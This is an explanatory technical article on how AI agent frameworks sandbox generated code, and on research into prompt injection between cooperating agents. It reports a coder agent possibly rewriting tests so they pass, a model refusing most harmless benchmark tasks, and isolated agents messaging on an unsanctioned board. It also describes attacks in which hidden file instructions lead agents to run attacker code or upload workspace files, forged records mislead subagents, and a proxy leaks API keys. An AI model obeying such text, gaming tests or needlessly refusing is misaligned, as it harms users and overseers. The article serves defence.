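| E2B | A hosted microVM |
| Modal | A hosted sandbox |
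| Blaxel | A hosted virtual machine that can resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds |

Version 1.25.0 also offered a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers can run in isolation. Neither the newer reference nor the front page of Hugging Face's *smolagents* lists this sandbox, so the company has probably dropped it. Version 1.26.0, released on 29 May 2026, was still the newest in early September, according to piwheels' *smolagents*.

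At the start of a run, smolagents sends the agent's state, including its variables, to the sandbox. It then calls the model from the host, where the model key stays. It sends each program the model writes to the sandbox and receives the output.

The tools have to be available in the sandbox, because the generated program calls them as functions. A carelessly written `read_file` function could open only the sandbox's files, unlike the one in Microsoft's arrangement. But a tool that needs a password will fail unless the developer puts the password in the sandbox.

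smolagents passes extra options to Docker when it creates a container, so a developer can set a memory limit, which AutoGen's executor doesn't allow. Cutting off the network is harder. The host sends code to the container through a network port, so disabling the container's network would disable the executor too. The developer would have to block outgoing traffic in some other way, such as with a firewall.

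Hugging Face's documentation describes no automatic fallback to the local interpreter when a remote executor is unavailable. That is safer than CrewAI's old behavior, which did fall back, but a developer who forgets to set `executor_type` still gets the local interpreter without an error.

### Results that can attack the host

Output from the sandbox can also be dangerous. When a program returns an object, such as a table of results, smolagents converts it into data, sends it to the host and rebuilds it there. Earlier versions could use pickle, a Python format that can include instructions to run code during rebuilding. Hostile code in the sandbox could therefore return an object that ran code on the host.

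GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in the remote executor. It let attackers run code with the permissions of the account running smolagents, without needing a bug in Docker or the microVM. By default, smolagents now accepts only JSON, a format for plain data, and raises an error if it can't safely convert an object. Developers can turn pickle back on for compatibility, but Hugging Face advises doing so only if they fully trust the environment where the code runs. That advice excludes developers who use a sandbox because the code is untrusted.

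### Why a second agent needs a key in the sandbox

In smolagents, a manager agent can call other agents, known as managed agents. Suppose a manager uses a coding agent to repair a failing test. The manager's model writes a Python program that calls the coding agent like a function. If that program runs in E2B, the call to the coding agent runs there too, and the coding agent can't reach its own model because smolagents leaves the model's API key on the host.

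Hugging Face therefore says that sandboxing only the code doesn't yet work with managed agents. A developer can still run two independent agents in turn and use ordinary code on the host to pass the first one's answer to the second, so neither agent's program has to call the other.

Hugging Face tells developers who want to use managed agents in a sandbox to run everything there. In its E2B example, the developer's program creates a sandbox, installs smolagents in it and sends it the complete source code for a manager agent and a coding agent. The program also passes in `HF_TOKEN`, the key for Hugging Face's model service, as an environment variable.

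Neither agent in this example has a remote executor, so their generated code runs in the local interpreter, which is now inside E2B. The interpreter blocks the `os` module, which code normally uses to read environment variables. Code that escaped the interpreter could read the key and both agents' messages, because they are all in one Python process. It would still have to break out of the microVM to reach the developer's machine.

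Hugging Face's Docker example runs the code as a user with few permissions and no Linux capabilities, and limits the container to 512 MB of memory and 100 processes. These settings protect the host better than AutoGen's defaults, but they do little to protect the API key, which the container holds as an environment variable. The network also has to stay open so that the agents can call their models.

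### How OpenHands made the container optional

*OpenHands* (2024), the original paper on the platform, describes how each agent action leads to an observation, such as the output of a test. In the first version, now called V0, the agent ran in one process and communicated over the network with a separate server, which carried out its actions inside a Docker container. The container was mandatory.

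The current version, V1, is built on a library called the Software Agent SDK, which runs the agent and its tools in one process on the host by default. A container is optional. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, give several reasons for the change:

- The agent could continue after the sandbox had crashed, or the sandbox after the agent had crashed, which corrupted the session.
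- When several users shared a deployment, one user's demanding task could exhaust a container's resources and crash other users' agents.
- Some developers wanted to run tools directly on their own machines. OpenHands had to add exceptions and duplicate code to support this.
- The Model Context Protocol assumes that agents can act locally, with direct access to files, credentials and programming tools.

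The crashes are a reason to put the agent and its tools in the same place, which could be a container. Only the last two points support making the container optional, and they concern convenience and compatibility rather than security.

The same distinction applies to the developers' main evidence. For 15 days, OpenHands ran both versions for users at the same time and counted the errors caused by its own software. V0 had 78.0 errors per 1,000 conversations and V1 had 30.0, a reduction of 61%. Most of V0's errors came from the connection between the agent and its sandbox. The largest group, at 43.0 per 1,000 conversations, was authentication failures between the two. V1 had no errors of this kind because it no longer used the connection.

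This is good evidence that separating an agent from its tools can make a service less reliable, though Wang and colleagues don't report how they assigned users to each version. It isn't evidence for removing the sandbox. OpenHands designed its containers for services with many users, so V1 probably ran with the agent inside a container during the comparison.

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop the other way, out of the virtual machine, also for reliability. Neither arrangement is always more reliable. An agent on the host can report that its sandbox has failed, but it can also lose its connection to the sandbox or fall out of sync with it on the state of a task.

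### What runs when nobody chooses a container

In the simplest OpenHands program, the developer gives the agent a model and the path to a project. This local mode doesn't need Docker, and OpenHands presents it as suitable for prototypes and simple uses. The agent's commands run directly in the host's shell with the user's permissions. As with AG2's shell tool, the project path sets where the agent works but doesn't confine it there.

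The documentation lists this mode's isolation as "Process" and recommends the mode for development and trusted code (OpenHands). An ordinary process with the user's full permissions would score 0 on Fahmy's scale. An agent's code is also hard to treat as trusted if the agent has just read a bug report from a stranger.

The SDK does include an approval system. A security analyser rates each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a separate policy determines which actions need the user's approval. The built-in analyser uses ratings from the agent's own model, which adds a risk field to each tool call. A prompt injection that makes the model run a harmful command might therefore also make it rate the command as low risk. Developers can replace the analyser with one that doesn't depend on the model.

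Developers should also be careful with `Workspace`, a shortcut for creating workspaces. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, it returns a remote workspace if the developer supplies a server address, and a local one otherwise. If a program reads the address from an empty setting, it could run the agent on the host without raising an error. Using `DockerWorkspace` directly avoids this.

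### A coding session in a container

Suppose a developer asks OpenHands to repair a failing test and chooses `DockerWorkspace`. The SDK then works as follows:

1. It starts a container with an agent server, a program that can run the whole agent. The official image also includes a code editor, a desktop and a browser.
2. The developer's program sends the agent's configuration to this server, including its tools and model settings.
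3. The server rebuilds the agent and starts its loop inside the container.
4. The model requests a tool, for instance to run the tests. The SDK checks that the request has the right format and turns it into an action.
5. The tool carries out the action in the container and returns an observation, here the test results.
6. The server adds both to the conversation's log, sends them to the developer's program as they occur, and calls the model again.

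OpenHands V0 ran the agent on the host and sent each action to the container. V1 runs the agent inside the container, so its actions stay there. The container's server calls the model, so it needs a key or some other access to the model service.

The SDK has a secret registry for other credentials, such as a database password. When a shell command mentions a registered secret by name, the shell tool supplies the secret as an environment variable for that command and replaces its value with `<secret-hidden>` in the output. This keeps the secret out of the model's context if a command prints it by accident. But the command receives the real value, so a hostile program could send it over the network, or perhaps get it past the filter by printing it in reverse.

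### Which files and agents share the workspace

Switching from local mode to Docker takes a few lines of code, but it can change which files the agent can access. In an example from OpenHands, the local version gives the agent the current directory. The Docker version specifies only a container image and mounts no directory, so the agent would start without the developer's project. Someone would have to upload the project or download it into the container. The SDK has functions for copying files in and out.

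Copying the project protects the original, since the agent can delete only the copy. Mounting the project instead would expose the real files, as with AutoGen's executor.

An OpenHands agent can also delegate work to sub-agents. Wang and colleagues explain that each sub-agent has its own conversation but inherits its parent's model settings and workspace. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) examined the source code and found that by July 2026 this feature was off by default. When a developer turns it on, the main agent can start a sub-agent from a list of registered types and later resume it using a task ID. The main agent sends the task and receives the result as plain text, and the two agents share larger data through files in the workspace.

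In the session above, the main agent could ask a sub-agent to find out why the test fails. As in Deep Agents, only the sub-agent's answer would enter the main agent's context, but both agents could open and change anything in the workspace.

### What each arrangement protects

The table compares smolagents using E2B for generated code with OpenHands running in Docker.

| | Code in the sandbox (smolagents with E2B) | Agent in the sandbox (OpenHands with Docker) |
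|---|---|---|
| Loop that calls the model | Host | Sandbox |
| Model key | Host | Sandbox, unless a proxy holds it |
| Message history | Host | Sandbox, with events also sent to the developer's program |
| Tools | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| Other agents | Managed agents don't work | Sub-agents share the sandbox |

Putting the whole agent in the sandbox gives the host more protection. Sandboxing only the code protects the local environment better, as Hugging Face says, mainly in comparison with using no sandbox. The framework still runs on the host and has to process whatever the sandbox returns, as the pickle flaw showed. If the framework is inside too, an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains control of the sandbox rather than the developer's machine. Anthropic also places Claude Code, its coding agent, inside the boundary in all the configurations it describes for secure deployment. Both arrangements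 still depend on the strength of the container.

Sandboxing only the code protects the model key better, because generated code can't read a key that stays outside the sandbox. Developers who want the whole agent inside can reduce the risk by giving it a less powerful key. In one of OpenAI's services, the sandbox receives a key that can only connect it to the service, and OpenAI warns that generated code can read even this key. For other companies' keys, OpenAI recommends a proxy, as Anthropic does. E2B now advertises a vault for keys that an agent can use but never read. A proxy or vault can prevent code from stealing a key, but hostile code could still send requests through the proxy and run up the developer's bill.

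Neither arrangement isolates agents from each other if they share a sandbox. A container or microVM limits what the code inside can do to the outside, and the limits are the same for every agent. If a programmer agent and a reviewer agent work in one OpenHands container, their shell commands normally run under the same user account, so they can change the same files. The SDK stores messages as ordinary JSON files, so if OpenHands saves its conversation logs in that container, the reviewer may also be able to read the programmer's messages.

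If the loops ran on the host, generated code couldn't reach those messages. But if both agents sent their code to one sandbox, they would share its files, like agents with a common executor in AutoGen. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a boundary between the agents, such as separate user accounts with different permissions or a sandbox for each agent.

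## Tests of hostile messages passed between agents

Agents in separate sandboxes still have to read each other's messages, so a hostile message can do damage without escaping a sandbox. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) that text in a file or web page can change which agent acts next and lead the group to run an attacker's code.

### The 2025 experiment

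In the experiment, a user gives a team of agents an ordinary job involving a file or web page that contains hostile text. One agent reads the text and reports to the orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next. The orchestrator then calls an agent that can run code, although the job doesn't require running code. The attacker never contacts that agent directly.

The researchers tested CrewAI, MetaGPT (a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company) and AutoGen, which they ran with three orchestrators, including MagenticOne's. They used four models from 2024, two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, and ran each variant of the attack ten times. For comparison, they tried ordinary prompt injections and direct requests for the harmful action.

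With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages made the system run the attacker's code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded every time. They worked even when the individual agents resisted ordinary injections and refused harmful requests.

With only ten runs, small differences between variants mean little. An attack that works 80% of the time would succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine. The percentages also describe models that are two years old, so they aren't reliable as failure rates for current ones.

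### Why one agent's refusal may not protect the group

Even if the agent that reads the file recognises a suspicious request and declines to act on it, it still has to tell the orchestrator what it found. The attacker's text then enters the orchestrator's context as a report from another agent on the team, and the orchestrator may treat it as a problem to solve. If it passes the problem to the coding agent, that agent receives the task from the same source as its legitimate tasks.

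In an AutoGen group chat, CodeExecutorAgent may run the code without a model, so no model is left to refuse.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes a test that isolates this trust between agents. One agent passed a harmful command to another with terminal access, with no injected text to disguise it, and every model tested carried it out. The test starts with an attacker already in control of the calling agent, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would gain that control.

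### What a container could have prevented

Triedman and colleagues report two kinds of harm from misdirected agents: malicious code running on the user's own device, and theft of sensitive data from inside a container. A container doesn't prevent the misdirection, but it can limit the resulting harm.

| What happens | Could a container have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator calls an agent that the job didn't need | No |
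| The attacker's code reads or changes files on the host | Yes, unless the developer mounted those files or the code exploits a flaw in the container system |
| The code sends out data from inside the container | Only if the developer had also closed the network |
| An agent leaks data using tools it is allowed to use | No, if the tools work outside the container |

With its open network, AutoGen's Docker executor would have protected most of the host's files but not the data inside the container.

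An attack can leak data without running code. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked an orchestrator whose specialised agents included one that queried databases. A single injection in public data led several agents to leak private data. The system's access controls didn't prevent this because the database agent was allowed to read the private records, and the injection prompted it to do so. Naik and colleagues found both reasoning and non-reasoning models vulnerable, including to attackers who didn't know how the system worked.

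### Replications on newer models

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025) presented working demonstrations. These confirm that people outside the original group can build such attacks, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system, compared with 43% for injections in outside content, such as a response from an online service. Despite its recent date, the paper used older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

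*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on current models. It ran MagenticOne without extra defences on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and attacks succeeded in 65.0% of trials with Sol and 52.2% with Terra. But its attacker is stronger than the one in the 2025 experiment, which controlled only a file or web page. The attacker in *Kaer* controls an agent outright and writes everything that agent returns. The results therefore show that MagenticOne's orchestrator is still easy to misdirect once an agent is hostile, but not how easily a web page could make an agent hostile.

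Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code and Codex against an attacker who could only add files. Each product had to answer 180 questions about fictional facts from a collection of documents. The researchers planted forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. Two clues showed that each was forged: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it had no catalogue entry. The lead model, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, either read the files itself or relied on a subagent's report.

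| Product and forgery | Lead model reads the files | Weaker subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note from a supposed archivist | 1 wrong of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, note from a supposed archivist | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

Explicit instructions planted in the files failed in every test where Wang and Mannby used them. The forgeries that worked contained no requests and looked like records. In the combined test, Claude Opus 5 pointed out the missing catalogue entry every time it read the forgery itself, but the weaker subagent's report mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Even when the report mentioned the missing entry, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 21 times, so some of the errors came from the lead model.

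Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety depends on its weakest agent, but their results complicate this. They count only two errors in 1,080 trials in which strong models read the files themselves, but that total excludes the forgeries that fooled them. For example, Codex accepted a plain correction notice in 172 of 180 trials without delegating any work.

The researchers also forced the delegation by taking away the lead model's file tools in Claude Code and instructing Codex to use a subagent, so the results don't show how often either product would delegate this way on its own. No attacker's code ran. The harm was a wrong answer, which a container can't prevent. The attack failed when Wang and Mannby tried it in a code repository. They suggest it failed because the lead model could check the claim there with a single search, but they haven't tested that explanation.

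In one of the smaller tests, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a subagent's tool result, but only 46% when the same text arrived as a message from a peer agent. Calling an agent as a tool shares less of the conversation, but it may make the calling model more likely to believe the answer.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

CaMeL, a defence designed for single agents, divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a program that determines which tools to call. The other, like the second model in FIDES, processes untrusted text but has no tools. The untrusted text can't add a tool call because the model that writes the program never reads it.

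*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In its example, a user asks for job applications to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. An orchestrator gets the data from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. The summary carries a hostile instruction from the database. CaMeL treats the instruction as untrusted data until it reaches the notification agent, which receives it as part of its user's request. That agent sends the Slack message and also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

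The researchers show that this weakness is general. They define control-flow integrity as the property that a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information determines which tools run. Now take any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. The agent with that tool must have a child agent below it or a parent above it:

- If it has a child, some user request will make it read the data and write the result into the child's instructions.
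- If it has a parent, some request will make the parent receive the data and write it into the next instruction to the same agent.

In both cases, untrusted data shapes an agent's plan, so the group lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to accept such requests, and it shows only that an unsafe request exists, not that most requests are unsafe.

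The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the program blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the notification agent's planning model would receive only an instruction to send the supplied text, not the text itself.

The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of an existing prompt-injection benchmark, with 949 attacks for each model and setup:

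| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL accounts for most of the improvement, and the danger was mainly in two older models. The attacks' zero success rate against GPT-5.5 without a defence may reflect the benchmark more than the model, since Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods might do better. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its software tracking every link between a tool's output and an instruction, and the current version can miss some indirect links.

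The defence makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add steps that the data later showed were necessary.

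Refusals can make a system less useful even without an attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because it recognised a security test. This seems inconsistent with another result, in which Fable 5 completed 69.1% of the harmless tasks without CaMeL. The refusal count may come from a different setup or include tasks that the system finished anyway.

Multi-CaMeL might not stop the forged records in Wang and Mannby's test. It prevents untrusted text from adding actions to a plan, but false information can still pass through the data channel and appear in the answer.

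### Restricting how the plan can change

ControlValve, a later defence from the group behind the 2025 experiment, limits the orchestrator. According to Mallick and colleagues, it creates a policy for each task specifying which agents may run and which may communicate. A model also writes rules for checking what passes between them. If a check fails, ControlValve can choose another agent, but only one that the policy already permits. This is a problem when a task needs an agent that nobody anticipated.

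Mallick and colleagues' own system, Kaer, lets the planner change the plan after an agent fails. The failing agent can only pick a reason from a fixed list, so the planner never reads its free text. The planner can then make only certain kinds of repair, and each new plan has to comply with the original policies.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, Sol / Terra | Harmless tasks completed, Sol / Terra |
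|---|---|---|
| ControlValve | 30.2% / 19.6% | 54.3% / 34.3% |
| Kaer | 7.7% / 12.0% | 64.3% / 65.7% |

Kaer's advantage is large, but its developers also built the benchmark, and they designed it around tasks where the plan has to change. ControlValve might do better on tasks with a predictable sequence of steps. Kaer's main weakness is that an agent can claim success and return a harmful result. An additional check by a language model raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8% on both models.

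*SafeFlow* (2026) reports that its defence cut average attack success across four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7% with a DeepSeek model. With five other models running the defence, the average was 8.0% to 12.0%. SafeFlow also scored best on a measure that takes harmless tasks into account, so it didn't get these results just by refusing everything. But the benchmarks cover a broad range of harmful agent behaviour, and the figures don't show results for hostile messages between agents separately.

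Simpler measures can help too. In one of Wang and Mannby's tests, forged records caused 15 errors in 40 trials. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record cut the errors to 3, and using a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1. The samples are too small to tell which measure works better. Wang and Mannby also don't report how often such a verifier rejects genuine records.

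### Objections to the evidence

A team that reads web pages, runs code and lets a model choose the next agent gives an attacker everything they need. MagenticOne comes with all three features, so the 2025 test wasn't artificial in that respect. CrewAI has since removed its code interpreter, and a developer who gives a team no way to run code avoids the worst outcome. The objection that the test configurations were bound to fail applies more strongly to the newer tests, which force delegation or assume a hostile agent. None of them measures how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

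A better reason to doubt the original percentages is that they came from older models. Current models resisted explicit instructions in Wang and Mannby's test, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo. Progress is uneven, though. In what appear to be legal tasks, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that injections succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, but 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's equivalent. These tests didn't involve messages between agents, but they suggest that injection is still a problem for newer models.

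The evidence is weakest on human approval, because none of these experiments measures how well people catch a misdirected agent. Approval would probably have stopped some of the 2025 attacks, since a user who wants a file summarised has good reason to reject a program that contacts an unknown server. But the request would come from the user's own agents and might seem routine, like the setup instructions that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude. If the attack uses a forged record, the user may see only a wrong answer and have no action to approve.

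## What a container leaves open when agents write and run code in a loop

Suppose a user asks three agents, a planner, a coder and a tester, to make an online shop's software import a supplier's price list. The planner divides up the job, the coder writes the code, and the tester runs the tests and reports failures for the coder to fix. A program on the host calls the models and keeps a separate message history for each agent. All the agents' commands run in one container, under one user account, in a project directory that the container shares with the host. The container can access GitHub with a key stored inside it and download libraries from a package index.

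The container works perfectly throughout this example. To learn the supplier's format, the coder downloads a sample price list from the web. Someone has hidden an instruction in the file for any agent that reads it to add a step to the project that collects passwords and sends them to an outside server.

Agents in real systems share containers in this way for practical reasons. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a group of agents that tests web applications for security flaws. A coordinator plans the work, sandbox agents run commands, and a validation agent checks whether each suspected flaw is real. Each sandbox agent has its own model context, but all the agents on a job use one Docker container so they can reuse installed tools, downloaded files and login cookies. David and Gervais separate the contexts to keep the agents focused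 and the prompts short.

### Where the hostile instruction can travel

The coder's model reads the price list, so the instruction enters its context. The model may well ignore it, since attack rates vary widely between models. But if the coder reports the extra step as one of the supplier's requirements, the planner may turn it into a task.

The attack can spread through files without misleading another model. If the coder adds the step to a module that the tests load, the tester runs that step when it runs the tests. The tester's context might contain only the test command and a message that all tests passed.

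The instruction could also name a library to install. In a shared container, the tester's programs can load that library too. A tampered testing library could report success for tests that failed, and the agents would stop revising the code.

Each round of the coding loop gives the attacker another chance to use hostile code to feed new text to both models. The tester receives whatever the code prints, and the coder receives the tester's report.

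| Route | What can pass along it | What the container does |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The instruction, or a task based on it | Nothing, because messages travel through the program on the host |
| Project files | Code that the tester or the user later runs | Limits the code while it runs inside, but not if the user runs it on the host |
| Installed packages | Altered libraries | Keeps them off the host, but not away from the other agents |
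| Later runs | Project files, saved notes and packages | Deleting the container removes the packages but not the shared project files |

The container still prevents a lot of damage, because the password-collecting step can search the container and the project but not the user's browser or other projects.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published advice on sandboxing coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six more:

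| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory |
| Block file writes outside the workspace | Mandatory |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory |
| Block file reads outside the workspace | Recommended |
| Sandbox the whole development environment, including everything it starts | Recommended |
| Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended |
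| Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up | Recommended |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because an agent program can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the command does once it starts. If the program forbids the coder's download tool but permits the tests, a test can still make the download. A limit in the operating system applies to both the tool and the tests.

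In the example, the container already blocks access to host files outside the project directory. The other controls need more work, and none of the nine separates agents that share a workspace.

### The workspace the agents share

The coder and the tester can both edit the code and the tests. Even without an attacker, a coder that can't fix a bug might change the test so that it passes. An attacker can use any file that one agent writes to affect what another agent runs.

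A developer can reduce the problem by giving the agents separate user accounts inside the container. The coder's account could have write access to the source code but not to the tests. Before each test run, ordinary program code could copy the new source into a clean directory, leaving behind anything else the coder had changed.

The tests need their own account with very few permissions, because running them also runs the code the coder wrote. If that account can read the GitHub key, hostile code in the project can read it as soon as the tests start. The account shouldn't have access to keys or write access to the original project.

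These measures make the loop slower and more awkward. Legitimate work fails when an agent lacks a permission it needs, for instance when a new feature requires changing an old test. A clean directory may also need its own copy of every library. MAPTA avoids this duplication by sharing one container.

Agents may also find communication channels that the developer didn't plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

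### Files that programs on the host later trust

The example mounts the project directory with write access, as AutoGen's Docker executor does, so the coder's changes appear immediately on the host, where other programs may act on them. A code editor might read a settings file when the user opens the project, and some settings define hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at certain moments. If the coder adds a hook, it may later run on the host with the user's full permissions, even though the container confined the coder while it worked.

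Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company received three reports of attacks that ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, an attacker could put a hook in the settings file of a project that a developer might download. Claude Code read the settings at start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

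That fix protects a user who declines to trust a stranger's project. It helps less in the online shop example, because the user already trusts the project and would probably accept.

NVIDIA's stricter rule covers this case. Agents shouldn't be able to change configuration files at all, even with the user's approval in the development environment, so the user has to edit those files directly. A developer could enforce this by mounting the files as read-only. GitLab says its platform reads the configuration for its own coding agents only from a project's default branch, the main version of the code. An agent's edit to that configuration therefore has no effect until it reaches that branch.

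Read-only configuration stops agents from doing some useful work, such as updating build settings. It also requires a complete list of the files that host programs treat as instructions, and each new extension can add files to that list.

Ordinary source code remains a danger too. If the user runs the finished importer on the host, the hostile step runs with it. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't address manipulated output, which the company leaves to the user. Testing the project only inside the container would help, but someone eventually has to use the code.

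If an agent works on a private copy of the files, the user can check its changes before accepting them. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, normally mounts the developer's real files with write access. According to Tessl's *running sbx sandboxes*, a community guide, it also has a clone mode in which the agent works on its own copy and can only read the original. The user then has to fetch the changes, which adds a step, and clone mode helps only if the user examines the changes before running or merging them.

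### Network services the container can reach

The coder needs to download libraries, so blocking the whole network would stop part of its work. NVIDIA recommends using a proxy or firewall to allow connections only to a short list of destinations. It also advises limiting which servers handle domain name lookups, because a program can leak data through the lookups.

Such a list would stop the password-collecting step from contacting an unknown server. But code can still leak data through a permitted domain, as it can with Hyperlight's list. In the example, it could put the passwords in a GitHub repository that the attacker can read.

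Anthropic encountered this problem in Cowork, whose virtual machine needed to contact Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher reported that a file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

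Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as permitting everything an agent can do there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to the virtual machine they come from, so an attacker's key no longer works.

This is a good fix when one company controls both the agent and the service. It is harder to apply to GitHub or a package index, because the proxy has to distinguish the user's account and legitimate actions from everything else on the service. Custom proxies can also have bugs. Anthropic found that its own proxy had failed, while the established virtual machine and container software had held up well.

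A developer can avoid some of the risk by installing the libraries before the agents start and then blocking access to the package index. The coder then has to work without any library the developer didn't anticipate.

Network rules also don't apply if the sandbox that enforces them fails to start. By default, GitLab's agent platform then runs without the sandbox and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make it refuse to run instead. GitLab warns that even this setting can't guarantee isolation if a project supplies its own container image, because the check then relies on software that the project provides.

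### Credentials that code can read or use

The GitHub key in the example is inside the container, so any program with sufficient permissions there can read it. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a similar problem in its hosted sandboxes. When a developer signed in to a sandbox using Daytona's tools, a process inside the sandbox held the developer's API credential in memory. The standard setup also let users gain administrator access without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could obtain the credential and impersonate the developer. Daytona fixed the flaw on 9 April 2026, the day it received the report.

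Docker Sandboxes tries to keep such keys out of the microVM by using a proxy on the host, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent's requests leave the microVM with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key, which it normally gets from the operating system's password store.

Hostile code can't read the key but can still use it through the proxy, for example to delete a GitHub repository if the key permits it. The same applies to the SSH keys developers use to log in to servers and sign their work. Docker lets programs in the sandbox request signatures with these keys but not copy them, so a hostile program might sign a change in the developer's name.

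### How Docker Sandboxes leaked keys from outside the microVM

In Docker Sandboxes, a packaged agent configuration called a kit specifies which domains should receive each credential. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, developers have had to approve the credentials that certain third-party kits request. Docker records the service and the approved domains. According to its documentation, it prompts the developer again if a kit requests a domain outside that approval.

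Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the program didn't enforce this rule. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, he reported that an attacker could obtain one honest approval and then change the kit. The proxy checked that the developer had approved the service but didn't check the approved domains, so it sent the real key wherever the current version of the kit specified.

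The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes Kennedy's test. He first approved a kit that sent a dummy key only to Anthropic's service, then replaced it with a version that named his own test server. When he created another sandbox, Docker showed no new prompt and the proxy sent the dummy key to that server. The log recorded a permitted connection, but not that the proxy had added a key.

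The leak came from the program on the host that was supposed to protect the key, so code didn't have to escape from the microVM. A network list might not have stopped it, because Kennedy found that a new version of a kit could add its own server to the sandbox's list without approval.

According to Docker's description of the flaw, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, the attack could affect only developers who had approved the service and later launched the modified kit. The hostile price list couldn't have caused the leak on its own, because the attacker needed control of a kit that the developer used. The Hacker News reported no known attacks as of 1 December.

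Under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system, Kennedy rated the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rated it 5.6. The scores differ partly because Kennedy and Docker disagreed about whether to count harm outside the sandbox, in this case damage to the account that a stolen key opens. The flaw affected thirteen built-in integrations that shared the same code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic's.

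Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the new version enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval without any destinations as missing. PCQuest advises developers to review their approvals and replace any keys that may have leaked. The log is little help in identifying these keys, so a cautious developer would replace every key that a third-party kit could use in the affected versions.

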